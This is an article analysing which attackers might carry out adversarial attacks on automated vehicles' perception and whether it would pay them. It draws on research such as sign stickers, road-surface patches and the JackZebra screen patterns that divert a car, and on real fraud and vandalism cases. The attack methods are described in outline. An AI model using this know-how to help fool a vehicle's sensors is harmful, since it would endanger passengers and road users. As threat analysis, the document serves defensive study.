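# Who would attack the perception of automated vehicles, and what it would cost them

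## How perception attacks work and how an attacker would weigh one

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that does some or all of its own steering, braking and accelerating. It relies on cameras and other sensors, and on software that interprets what they record. Much of that software consists of machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns in many examples and only partly from rules an engineer wrote. These models can make serious mistakes on inputs that look harmless to a person. An input designed to make a model err is called an adversarial example. Since about 2017, researchers have been making adversarial examples for the road, such as stickers on signs, patches on the asphalt, projected light and oddly shaped objects.

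Researchers initially disagreed about the danger. In 2017 one group advised readers not to worry about adversarial examples in automated vehicles, but a year later two other groups fooled camera-based detectors with physical objects. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a survey of the field, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 53 papers, of which 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented an effective new defence. Researchers in this field mostly study whether an attack can work. Whether anyone has a reason to carry one out is a separate question that depends on what the attacker would gain, what the attack would cost, what legal consequences the attacker might face and what else the attacker could do instead.

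### From sensor data to a driving decision

Automated vehicles use three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour images and are the only one of the three that can read what is on a sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance and shape of nearby objects. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures speed. Perception is the part of the driving system that turns this data into a description of lanes, signs and objects.

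Suppose a car is approaching a stop sign. Its camera captures many images a second. In each image, a detection model marks a region, labels it "stop sign" and assigns a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the car adds the sign to its description of the scene. A tracking step links detections from one image to the next, so the sign stays in the description even if the model misses it for a moment. Meanwhile, localisation works out where the car is, often using a stored map, and prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning then chooses an action, such as slowing down and stopping at the line, and the controls apply the brakes.

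In 2022, Shen and colleagues found this division into modules in nearly all industrial systems. They described the alternative, a single "end-to-end" network that turns sensor data into driving commands, as something used for demonstrations. That description is now out of date, since Tesla moved its customers' cars to a largely end-to-end design in 2024. Such a network may never produce a list of signs and objects, but it still has to respond to them, so an attacker can still try to make it respond wrongly.

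A perception error does not always affect braking. A car that misses a stop sign from far away but detects it at forty metres still stops. Tracking can also fill gaps in detection, and the sign may already be on the car's map. Shen and colleagues simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that results for the detection model alone often contradicted those for the whole vehicle. An attacker cares about what the car does, but much of the attack literature reports only how often the model erred, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on it.

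### Driver assistance and robotaxis

The engineering body SAE sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2 the system steers, or controls speed, or does both, while a human driver watches the road and stands ready to take over at any moment. This is driver assistance, and it is what carmakers sell to the public; as Mueller, in *Advanced driver assistance*, puts it, the driver "will continue to share driving responsibilities for the foreseeable future". At level 4 the vehicle needs no driver, provided it stays within the areas and conditions that its developer has approved. A robotaxi is a level 4 vehicle that carries paying passengers. (Level 3 falls awkwardly in between: the driver may stop paying attention but must take over when the system asks.)

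For an attacker, driver-assistance systems differ from robotaxis mainly in that a driver may also have to be fooled. If a sticker hides a stop sign from a driver-assistance system, the driver can usually still see the sign and may brake. Nobody in a robotaxi is responsible for watching the road. Remote staff can step in when a Waymo robotaxi runs into trouble (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), but that probably does more to shorten a stoppage than to prevent a mistake that takes a second or two.

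### What counts as a perception attack

A perception attack is a deliberate change to what a vehicle's sensors detect, made from outside the vehicle so that the system misreads the road. Typical examples are paint on the road and stickers on a stop sign, according to Dede, Naydenov and colleagues in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency and its Joint Research Centre. They add that such attacks may not require any access to the vehicle's internal systems.

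Perception attacks differ from ordinary hacking, where an intruder gets malicious code into the car or tampers with a model before the maker installs it. A hacker has to get past digital defences, but may then be able to command the vehicle directly. An attacker with a sticker needs only a public road, but can only hope that the sticker makes the car misinterpret its surroundings.

Plain damage also differs from an attack that makes the system misread the road. If a thief saws down a stop sign, the car correctly detects no sign. If a vandal smashes a lidar unit, the system loses data, which it can often detect, but the damage doesn't make it report something false. Some cases are harder to classify. A bright light aimed at a camera may blind it or make it report something that isn't there, depending on the light and the camera. The distinction still matters because sawing and smashing take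 no knowledge of machine learning, and an attacker who would be satisfied with their results has little reason to learn any.

An attacker at the stop sign might want either of two errors. In a hiding attack, the system misses a real object. The detector's score for the sign stays below the threshold, and the car may drive through the junction. In an appearing attack, the system reports an object that is not there, so the car may brake for a stop sign on an open road. Changing a sign's label does some of both, because the system misses the real sign and reports one that is not there. Dede and colleagues show that a sticker-like pattern on an image of a "keep right" sign led a sign-recognition model to report "priority road" instead. In another of their demonstrations, changes spread across the whole image produced more than 100 sign detections, all with high confidence. That second demonstration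 altered the pixels directly, which someone standing at the roadside cannot do.

How hard it is to find a pattern that works depends on what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and can calculate how changing the sign's surface would affect the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such knowledge. One option is to try patterns on the real system and watch what happens, which takes access to a car and a good deal of time. Another is to develop the pattern on a different model, perhaps one that anyone can download, and rely on transfer, meaning that an attack made against one model also succeeds against another. Transfer can fail, so a stop-sign sticker that fools the downloaded model every time may have no effect on a real car.

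### The attacker's sum

An attacker who thinks about any of this in terms of profit faces a calculation like the following:

expected gain = N × s × V − crafting cost − placement cost − q × F

N is exposure, the number of times vehicles running the target model pass the attack before someone removes it. The chance of success on each pass is s, and V is what one success is worth to the attacker. Crafting cost covers the money, time, skill and testing needed to produce an attack that works on the target. Placement cost covers the money, effort and risk of putting it where vehicles will meet it and keeping it there. The last term is the expected penalty: q is the chance that the authorities catch and punish the attacker, and F is the size of the punishment. (The risk in placement cost means things like standing in traffic. Arrest belongs under q, or the sum would count it twice.)

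In an invented example, 200 cars pass an attack, one in ten misbehaves as intended, and each success earns the attacker $50, for a total of $1,000. The attack costs $600 to craft and $100 to place, and a 2% chance of a punishment equivalent to $10,000 adds an expected $200, so the attacker expects to come out $100 ahead. At half the success rate, the attacker would expect to lose $400. At the original rate, using the same design at ten similar places would raise the expected gain to $6,400, because placement costs and penalties recur at every site but the crafting cost does not. This is why it matters so much whether many vehicles run the same model.

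The attacker should act only if the result is positive and higher than that of the best alternative way to reach the same goal, calculated the same way. For example, someone who can net $300 by throwing a brick has no reason to use a sticker attack that nets $100.

Two of the symbols need care. The first is s, which has to describe the final outcome. It is really a product: the chance that perception errs, times the chance that the error changes what the car does, times the chance that the changed behaviour gives the attacker what he wanted. A 90% success rate against a detector, followed by a 20% chance that the car runs the sign and a 5% chance that running it causes the desired event, comes to less than 1%. (Those figures are invented too.)

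Multiplying the number of passes, N, by the chance of success on each pass, s, assumes that every success is worth as much as the one before, which is wrong for an attacker who needs only one. Such an attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^N, if the passes are independent. With s at 1% and 100 passes, N × s gives one expected success, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. N also tends to shrink once the attack starts working, because a car that brakes hard for nothing leaves a record, and the operator may send someone to look.

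What the rule cannot do is supply a value for V where no market sets one. An insurance payout has a price. A protester's publicity doesn't, nor does a terrorist's massacre or an army's delayed convoy, and any dollar figure for them would be made up. In these cases the rule can still put the options in order. Setting the expected gain to zero and solving for V gives

break-even V = (crafting cost + placement cost + q × F) ÷ (N × s)

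which is the cost of one expected success, $45 in the example above. If a perception attack costs $5,000 per blocked junction and a parked lorry costs $200, then a protester who wants blocked junctions should use the lorry, however much he values them. The ordering holds only between methods that achieve the same thing on a similar scale, and it says nothing about whether the protester will act at all.

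### How many vehicles there are to attack

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put it at about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. Two safety recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The cars provide more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua reported that month. Most of the rides are in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives about 357,000 a week there for September, from state data, and adds that nearly half the miles carry no passenger. An empty car passing an attack still counts towards N, but its V is zero for an attacker who is after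 the passengers.

Distance is the better guide to exposure. In its newest figures, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 across five metropolitan areas. Waymo's total through March was 220.6 million, so the fleet covered about 51 million miles in three months, or a little under 4 million a week. That roughly agrees with the "over 4 million miles weekly" that Waymo gave around March.

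These miles are concentrated in a few places. The table uses Bloomberg estimates that *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relayed in September. Most of the entries are lower bounds, so the densities calculated from them in the last column are rough.

| Area | Waymo vehicles | Service area (km²) | Vehicles per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 | about 1.4 |
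| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 | about 2.9 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 | about 0.6 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 | about 0.8 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 | about 0.8 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 | about 0.8 |

Exposure can also drop to zero suddenly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. An attack beside a freeway would now affect no driverless Waymo cars, only test cars with a specialist behind the wheel.

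Driver assistance is far more common. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system in the third quarter of 2026, up 67% in a year, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a Tencent report on Tesla's results. That is nearly 390 for every Waymo vehicle. By the end of September, Tesla's own robotaxis had driven just under 3.2 million kilometres in total without a driver, about half of what Waymo's cars cover in a week.

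Counting every make is harder, and the available figures are estimates or forecasts. VTRC, Virginia's transportation research council, estimated that 8% of the state's vehicles had lane centering in 2022 and 16% had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. If the country resembled Virginia, over 20 million of the more than 250 million registered vehicles in the United States would have had lane centering that year. The National Safety Council cites a forecast that 24% of vehicles will have both features by 2029. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision looks imminent, is more widespread. HLDI, an insurance industry research institute, predicted in 2022 that 43% of registered vehicles would have it by 2026. Those vehicles come from many manufacturers and run many different models, so an attacker cannot use the whole total as N. Nearly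 all of them also have a driver who can see the road.

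## Attackers who want money: fraudsters, robbers, extortionists, rivals and short sellers

Attackers who want money are the easiest to reason about, because V, the value of one success, is an amount of money. Making a car misread a stop sign earns nothing by itself. The attacker still has to profit from the mistake, whether through an insurer, a passenger, the operator, customers lost by a competitor or a falling share price, and that is often harder than fooling the car.

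### Fraudsters

People stage crashes for money without fooling any software. In a scheme that ran in New Orleans from about 2011 to 2024, personal injury lawyers paid drivers known as "slammers" to carry recruited passengers and collide with other vehicles, preferably 18-wheelers. The lawyers then sued over the passengers' injuries and often encouraged them to have unnecessary neck and back surgery, which raised the settlements. Prosecutors have charged 63 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Trial Jury Convicts New Orleans Personal Injury Attorneys* (2026), and in March 2026 a jury convicted two of the lawyers and two law firms.

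Payouts varied widely. FreightWaves' *How much jail time for the Louisiana staged truck accident attorneys?* mentions one of $4.5 million, while a staged crash with a bus settled for about $677,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. One lawyer's caseload is probably a better guide to the average. Tank Transport's *3 enter pleas in trucking scam* reports that he paid for 31 staged truck crashes and settled 17 of them for a total of about $1.5 million, or roughly $48,000 per crash staged. He kept some $358,000 in fees. If the remainder was split evenly among his 77 clients, who rode in the cars that were driven into lorries, each would have received about $15,000.

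The ring chose trucks for their large commercial insurance policies. "They didn't do it against cars," the head of Louisiana's trucking association told FreightWaves. A robotaxi is more like a truck in this respect because it has a large company behind it. Trial lawyers have noticed this, and Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises other lawyers on bringing claims against Waymo.

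Sources disagree about how common staged crashes are. *Hochul proposes sweeping auto insurance reforms to crack down on fraud* (2026) reports that New York had 1,729 staged crashes in 2023 and 43,811 suspected incidents of motor insurance fraud of all kinds in 2025. Streetsblog's *Hochul’s Car Insurance Plan Blows Fraud Way Out Of Proportion* counters that prosecutors in the New York City area have brought staged-crash cases against very few drivers. Few prosecutions could mean that there is little fraud, or that fraud is hard to prove, which would encourage fraudsters.

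A fraudster could use a perception attack in a few ways. A hiding attack might make a robotaxi fail to detect the fraudster's car and rear-end it, which would normally put the blame on the robotaxi. An appearing attack might make the robotaxi brake hard for nothing. The fraudster could then run into the back of it and blame the sudden stop, though this claim is weaker because the driver behind usually gets the blame. Or the fraudster could ride in the robotaxi and claim an injury from the braking.

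Fraudsters can already stage passenger injury claims without a technical attack. In April 2026, Uber and the insurer Liberty Mutual sued 14 people, alleging that they ordered late-night rides in New York, had an accomplice side-swipe the car within minutes and flee, and then claimed for injuries. *Uber and Liberty Mutual sue alleged fraud ring over staged crashes* (Romero, 2026) reports at least eight incidents and $312,979 in losses and expenses, or about $39,000 per incident. The court had not ruled on the allegations. The California Department of Insurance (2026) describes another alleged scheme, in which a couple sought nearly $39,000 for a crash and offered a participant $5,000 plus travel. If an accomplice with a car typically costs about $5,000, a perception attack has to compete with that price.

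Attacking a robotaxi's perception might have one advantage over brake-checking, the old method of braking in front of a vehicle to cause a rear-end collision. A robotaxi that keeps its distance and reacts quickly could be hard to trick that way. In the nearest known case, police in Tempe, Arizona, arrested a man in 2020 who admitted brake-checking a Waymo van until it ran into him, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo*. But 12News reported that a person was driving the van manually at the time, so the case doesn't show whether brake-checking works against the automated system. Waymo described the man as a disgruntled former vehicle operator, so he was probably motivated more by a grudge than by money. The press does not seem to have reported any prosecution for staging a crash with a robotaxi to collect insurance.

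The Tempe case does show that such a fraud would probably fail at the claim stage. Video from two Waymo vehicles showed the man pulling in front of them and braking to a stop. Even one camera can be enough to disprove a false claim. The California Department of Insurance's *‘Road rage doesn’t pay’* (2026) describes a driver in San Jose who brake-checked a truck, then told his insurer that the truck had hit him while he was stopped in traffic. The truck's dashcam showed otherwise, and a court sentenced him in July 2026 to 60 days in jail. A Waymo carries 29 cameras, which could record the altered sign or the odd object as well as the claimant's car. The fraudster also cannot stay anonymous, because an insurance claim needs a name.

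Video is less decisive if nobody recognises the attack. A patch that passes for a stain would leave the operator with footage of its own car braking for no visible reason, and the operator might settle a small claim quietly rather than hand over its records in court. A careful fraudster could perhaps get away with this once, but then one payout of $39,000 has to cover the whole cost of crafting the patch. Repeating the fraud creates a pattern. The plaintiffs in the Uber case say they connected the defendants through a shared address, bank account and iPhone. The New Orleans ring hit vehicles belonging to many companies, whereas Waymo would see every claim against its fleet and could compare them.

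Waymo has also sued a driver who, it says, deliberately sped up to rear-end one of its cars, The Independent reported. Cars with driver assistance are no better targets for this fraud, because an ordinary motorist usually has a smaller insurance policy than a trucking company and the driver is a witness.

### Robbers and kidnappers

A robber wants the vehicle to stop somewhere quiet. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes JackZebra, a system designed to divert a vehicle to a place the attacker chooses. The attacker drives ahead in a car with a screen on its rear, which shows patterns that push the victim's steering left, right or straight on. The system changes the patterns according to how the victim's vehicle responds. That vehicle keeps trying to return to its own route, so the attack has to keep working for the whole drive.

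Sun and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator on two research models, SimLingo and TCP, that steer mainly by a front camera. They paired each of 13 ordinary routes with three diversions, which passed through one, two or three junctions. A diversion succeeded if the car arrived within a few metres of the attacker's chosen spot before time ran out. Against each model, 34 of the 39 diversions succeeded.

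| Junctions on the diversion | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Longer diversions worked less often, since every junction gives the victim another chance to recover. This may matter little to a robber, who could follow the victim for most of its trip and begin the diversion only near the end. Sun and colleagues attribute most failures to simulator crashes, badly timed traffic lights and roads too narrow for the two cars. In further tests on a single route, the victim followed the whole diversion in 11 of 14 combinations of weather and lighting. Heavy rain and glare from a low sun defeated the attack in the other three. A defence that smooths suspicious parts of the camera image cut successes on one-junction routes from 13 of 14 to 9 of 14. In four of the five failures, however, the victim had completed 98–99%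 of the diversion, which is close enough for a robber waiting at the kerb to reach it.

The physical test was much more modest, using a toy-sized Donkey Car on two indoor tracks and a phone as the attacker's screen. The car's instructions were always to go straight, and the patterns turned it left and right as intended. This shows that the patterns can work with a real camera and real light, but not that they can divert a full-sized car that has been instructed to go somewhere else.

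Access to the driving model is a bigger problem for the attacker. In the main tests the attacker had the victim's model, or one that behaves like it, and Sun and colleagues assume that an attacker could obtain it once he knows the car's make and model. Anyone can download SimLingo or TCP, but a commercial operator's model is a trade secret. Sun and colleagues also tested patterns made for one version of TCP against two other versions, on four routes. One of the two followed the full diversion every time, and the other covered between 79% and 100% of it. But these versions are closely related, and the experiments included nothing like a Waymo, which runs different software and also has lidar, radar and a stored map.

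Sun and colleagues suggest targeting a taxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, a vehicle carrying cash or a politically sensitive vehicle. A taxi passenger carries a phone and a few cards. Even if the attack worked, a robber who spent $50,000 crafting it and took $500 per robbery (both figures are invented) would need 100 successes to break even. He could rob the same number of people on foot without that expense. A cash shipment would be worth more, but cash normally travels with guards, who would notice a wrong turn.

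Stopping the car is also easy without attacking its perception. In San Francisco in 2024, a man carrying a grocery bag blocked a Waymo with a passenger inside by standing in front of it (The Star, *Man brutally beats bystander after standoff with driverless car, US cops say*, 2024). In Austin, a group surrounded a Waymo and spent nearly 20 minutes trying to force their way in, according to Motor1. Cars with drivers are vulnerable too. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) has announced the indictment of two men accused of staging a collision to carry out a carjacking.

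Diverting the car to an empty lot would avoid the crowd, video and police that the Austin group attracted, but so would blocking the car on a quiet street. JackZebra therefore helps only a robber whose victim's own route never passes anywhere suitable, or a kidnapper who needs the victim at one particular place.

Cameras deter robbers less than fraudsters, because a robber files no paperwork and can cover his face. *Burglary Suspect Makes A Clean Getaway In A Waymo* (Hughes, 2026) describes a San Francisco burglar who arrived and left by Waymo, and police had made no arrest when it was published. The footage can still help an investigation. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* reports that Los Angeles police obtained and published Waymo video of a hit-and-run by another car. But if a robber used JackZebra, the pattern on his screen would most likely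 have no effect on a commercial vehicle, so the robbery would fail well before any footage mattered.

Robbers might go to more trouble for freight, because a trailer of electronics is worth far more than a passenger's phone and nobody is on board to resist. Sun and colleagues note that the company Aurora has begun driverless deliveries in Texas, though they do not discuss cargo theft. The thieves would still have to open and unload the trailer while the operator knew where its truck had stopped, and they could stop the truck just as well with a parked car as with a screen.

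### Extortionists

An extortionist threatens to keep disrupting a fleet until the operator pays. The nearest thing to an estimate of what this could earn comes from Shah and Nagaraja (2019), in *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles*. "DoS" stands for denial of service, an attack that stops a system from doing its job. They modelled a contest between driverless couriers, which choose routes, and an attacker, who places mobile units on selected roads. A unit jams the sensors of any courier that passes, which forces an emergency stop and costs the courier ten minutes. (Jamming is closer to blinding a car than to making it misread the road, but the sums would be the same for any attack that makes cars stop.)

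How many deliveries arrive late depends heavily on how the couriers choose their routes. With 30 units on the roads that lie on the largest number of shortest paths across London, 70% of deliveries were late. No deliveries were late when the couriers switched to partly random routes. The attacker could then move the units to roads that connect otherwise separate districts, which worked better against random routing. Shah and Nagaraja found that after both sides had adapted, 10 to 30 units could still delay 20–50% of deliveries in many cities.

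They estimated that the equipment would cost about £9,000 per unit, or roughly £250,000 for a city. They based their estimate of the operator's losses on a study of online shoppers, in which a retailer lost 14% of its repeat customers after one late delivery and 26% in total after two. To be cautious, they divided the 26% by about ten, which gave a loss of 2–3% of revenue in the affected city, a figure they describe as no more than a sanity check.

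Shah and Nagaraja do not discuss ransom, but an estimate of losses puts a ceiling on one. Let L be the operator's loss per day and T the number of days the attack would last if the operator refused to pay. Let p be the chance that paying really ends it. Refusing costs L × T. Paying a ransom R costs R plus the losses if the attacker carries on regardless, (1 − p) × L × T. So the operator should pay only if

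R < p × L × T

Waymo's California business gives a sense of scale. Its 357,000 or so rides a week there would bring in about $370 million a year at an assumed $20 a ride. A 2.5% loss is then about $25,000 a day. If the operator thinks there is an even chance that the attacker will keep his word, each further day of threatened disruption adds at most $12,500 to the ransom. Equipment for one city costs over $300,000, so the attacker would have to keep the disruption going for more than three weeks to break even, and for twice as long if he had to equip both San Francisco and Los Angeles. (All this assumes that taxi passengers react to delays as online shoppers do, which they may not.)

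The attacker would need three weeks to break even, and someone would probably find jamming equipment left next to a line of stalled cars before then. Shah and Nagaraja also assumed that the couriers belonged to different companies and did not share information about where attacks succeeded, which gives the attacker an advantage he would not have against Waymo. A single operator would know within minutes where its cars were stopping and could route the others around the place or send someone to look. But ten minutes is an optimistic estimate of how quickly someone can recover a disabled vehicle, and slower recovery would help the attacker, as would cheaper equipment. If cardboard boxes worked as well as lasers, the break-even time would fall to days or less.

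But the low value of p may be the hardest problem for the extortionist to fix. A ransomware gang can hand over a key that unlocks the victim's files. Someone who knows how to make robotaxis stop has nothing comparable to hand over, because he still knows how to do it after he is paid. He could reveal the flaw so that the operator can repair it, but then he would be selling a security finding, which many technology companies openly pay for.

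An extortionist might instead threaten one terrible crash. The most they could demand would be much higher, because a serious crash can cost the operator more than late rides ever would. An operator that took the threat seriously could suspend service in the area while the police investigated, and it would have little reason to believe that paying would make its passengers safe.

### Rivals

The most specific commercial motive in the attack literature is sabotage by a competitor. In *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed a patch, 3.6 by 36 metres, to look like dirt on the road. In tests on three highway drives, two recorded and one simulated, it took OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, out of its lane within 1.3 seconds, less than the 2.3 seconds an average driver needs to react.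 They name "business competition" as a likely incentive, because unsafe driving damages the maker's reputation even if nobody crashes, so a rival could cause it deliberately to gain an unfair advantage. They give no example of a company doing this and no estimate of what it would gain.

A single incident can be expensive. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi dragged her for about six metres. Cruise reportedly settled with her for $8–12 million (NZ Herald), a small part of its losses. California suspended the company's driverless licence, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its vehicles (Silicon UK, *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*). Its chief executive resigned, and the company fired nine other executives and cut almost a quarter of its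 staff (Fortune, 2024). In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The crash does not fully explain why GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business, so a rival tempted by that history might not get the same result. Fortune attributes the suspension to company officials misrepresenting what had happened, which an attacker cannot count on. Cruise was also in financial trouble regardless of the crash. According to KQED, it had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on less than $500 million in revenue. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* gives the future cost of development as GM's reason for leaving, and mentions that GM gave Cruise $850 million in June 2024, enough to last into the first quarter of 2025. On that budget, each month of delay from an incident costs a company like Cruise roughly $100 million.

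Waymo's trouble in November 2026 suggests that a stronger company loses much less. California banned its cars from freeways after repeated incidents, and this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in the state over safety (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). But the nationwide pause that followed affected only five of the company's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and its cars kept driving on city streets. To get the same result, a saboteur would have had to produce several convincing failures, each recorded on video, without anyone finding the cause.

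The main weakness in the business-competition theory is that the rival needs the public to notice the failure but never learn its cause. A car that briefly leaves its lane may attract no attention, but if it injures someone, investigators will examine the road, and a 36-metre printed patch is hard to explain innocently. Once they find it, coverage will focus on the sabotage. The targeted company may still look bad because its car was fooled, but the rival will look much worse.

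The rival also captures only part of what the victim loses. Waymo has one competitor fewer since GM gave up on Cruise, so the gain is not zero. But some customers who lose confidence in one robotaxi will avoid all of them, and new safety rules would apply to the saboteur's cars as well. Suppose the rival gains G if nobody discovers the plot and loses B if someone does. Leaving aside the cost of the attack, which is trivial for a company of this size, sabotage pays only if the chance of exposure, q, satisfies

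q < G ÷ (G + B)

If a company stood to gain $500 million (an invented figure) from an attack and to lose a $20 billion business if caught, it would need to be about 98% sure of never being found out. A plot would involve at least the engineers who craft the attack, the people who place it and whoever approves the money. Members of the New Orleans fraud ring had strong reasons to keep quiet, but two of its central figures pleaded guilty and testified against the others. A nearly bankrupt start-up has less to lose, so it could tolerate a higher risk of being caught, but it is poorly placed to win the customers Waymo would lose after an attack.

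A company that thinks its competitor's cars are unsafe can show people. In a March 2025 video watched by millions, the YouTube presenter Mark Rober showed a Tesla on Autopilot driving through a wall painted to look like the road ahead, while a car with lidar made by Luminar stopped in front of it. Dan O'Dowd, whose software company sells to carmakers, paid for a 2023 Super Bowl advertisement that showed Teslas hitting child-sized dummies. Tesla's supporters disputed the fairness of both demonstrations, but neither had to involve an unsuspecting driver or be kept secret. A rival with a working perception attack would do better to film it on a closed track than to use it on a public road.

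### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back later at a lower price. If the price falls by 5%, a $10 million position earns $500,000, less fees. Someone who knew that a carmaker's perception system had a serious flaw could take such a position and then publish the flaw. This person has advantages over the other attackers because the profit depends on the size of the bet, requires no contact with the victim, and may take only one convincing demonstration.

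The closest precedent comes from medical devices. In 2016 the security company MedSec found weaknesses in heart implants made by St. Jude Medical and took its findings to the investment firm Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares. MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the bet did. Muddy Waters published the allegations that August, and the shares fell by about 5% on the day of publication. St. Jude denied the claims and sued, but in January 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration confirmed that the devices had vulnerabilities, and the company issued a software fix.

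Short sellers have also targeted vehicle makers. In 2020 Hindenburg Research bet against the truck maker Nikola and revealed that the prototype shown moving in a promotional video was only rolling downhill. Hindenburg was exposing the company's own deception and did not need to tamper with a truck.

A short seller could publish a perception flaw, but it is doubtful that the share price would fall. At $20 a ride, Waymo's half a million rides a week would bring in about half a billion dollars a year, while the revenue of its parent, Alphabet, is hundreds of billions. A flaw in Waymo's cars might therefore have little effect on Alphabet's shares. Tesla is more exposed, since investors value it partly for its progress in automation. However, its shares often move by several per cent for unrelated reasons, and investors have already seen many videos of its software making mistakes, so they might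 not react to a report that a painted sign fooled another Tesla.

St. Jude's investors had to consider a possible recall of devices inside people's bodies. A carmaker can often send a software update overnight, which limits how long bad news lasts. A short seller would therefore want a flaw that is dangerous, easy to demonstrate and slow to repair. He could prove it with his own car on a closed track. A trader would need a public road only if he wanted a real crash, and his brokerage account would then show a large bet against the company placed shortly before it.

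## Attackers who want disruption, harm or military advantage

Vandals, protesters, publicity seekers, terrorists and armies don't measure success in money, so the useful question is whether fooling a car's perception would stop a robotaxi or frighten a crowd better than other methods would. Most of these groups also have a track record, which is better evidence of what they might try than guesswork.

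### Vandals and protesters

Waymo began testing on public roads in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2017. Over the next two years, people there carried out more than 20 reported attacks on its vans, according to Gardner Business Media's *Rage Against the Machine*. They threw rocks, slashed tyres, brandished guns, drove at the vans head-on, or stood in the way and yelled. One man said he was drunk, others boasted that messing with the vans was fun, and one couple said a van had nearly hit their child. A man arrested after waving a gun said he despised automated cars because an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in nearby Tempe.

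Waymo's vans were then driving about 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. That is roughly one reported attack per 900,000 miles, or more often if the vans drove less in the early months. At the same rate, there would be four or five reported attacks a week on today's fleet. This is only a rough estimate, since the Chandler vans usually had an employee on board who could report every incident.

The methods have hardly changed. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco stopped a Waymo by walking in front of it, then punched its windows, tried to lift it and yelled that he wanted to kill the three passengers for giving money to a robot. The attack lasted about six minutes, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story. Waymo would not direct the car away while someone was standing next to it. Bystanders eventually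 started cheering the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off when he moved away.

This method depends on the car correctly detecting a person nearby and stopping. A hiding attack would have defeated the man's purpose, because a car that failed to detect him might have driven on or hit him. An appearing attack could stop the car, but so can anyone who walks into the road, at no cost and with a success rate close to 100%.

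Vandals have occasionally interfered with sensors directly. The Star reports that in 2024 a San Francisco man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped robotaxi with passengers inside, which effectively disabled it. Covering sensors takes no knowledge of how the car interprets their data.

A perception attack can work after the vandal has gone home, but the Chandler attacks suggest that few vandals care much about this advantage. People attacked the vans even though the cameras usually recorded faces and number plates clearly enough to identify the attackers. Someone who is angry, drunk or showing off to friends also wants to see the result immediately, so breaking a window suits him better than placing a patch that might affect a car an hour later.

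Crowds have done much more damage. During Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024, people surrounded a Waymo, broke its windows and set it on fire with fireworks (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*). In June 2025, people tagged and burned Waymo cars during protests in Los Angeles (SFist, 2026). Those protests were about immigration raids, and Fortune (2025) reports that people also vandalised dumpsters and looted a shop. The cars were probably targets mainly because they were there, easy to recognise and easy to stop. People who want the news to show a burning car have no reason to make one misread a sign.

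Protesters who object to robotaxis themselves have been more inventive. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars, which stopped and didn't move until someone removed the cone. The group posted videos and encouraged others to join in, shortly before state regulators were due to vote on letting both companies charge for rides around the clock. The regulators approved the expansion in August.

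The cones are the closest that protesters have come to a perception attack. It is debatable whether the cars misread anything, since there really was an object on the bonnet, but the protesters exploited how the software responds to an unusual sight. They did this without any knowledge of machine learning. The method also suited a protest better than a carefully calculated sticker would, because anyone could copy it, passers-by could see what was happening, and a stalled car with a cone on its bonnet looks ridiculous on video.

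Robotaxis can also cause considerable disruption without being attacked. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo cars caused gridlock because they could not cope with junctions whose traffic lights were out. On 4 July 2026, they stalled in traffic lanes among San Francisco's holiday crowds and blocked key streets. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, then wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for a framework for such events, and said Waymo should have to prove that its cars can keep people moving.

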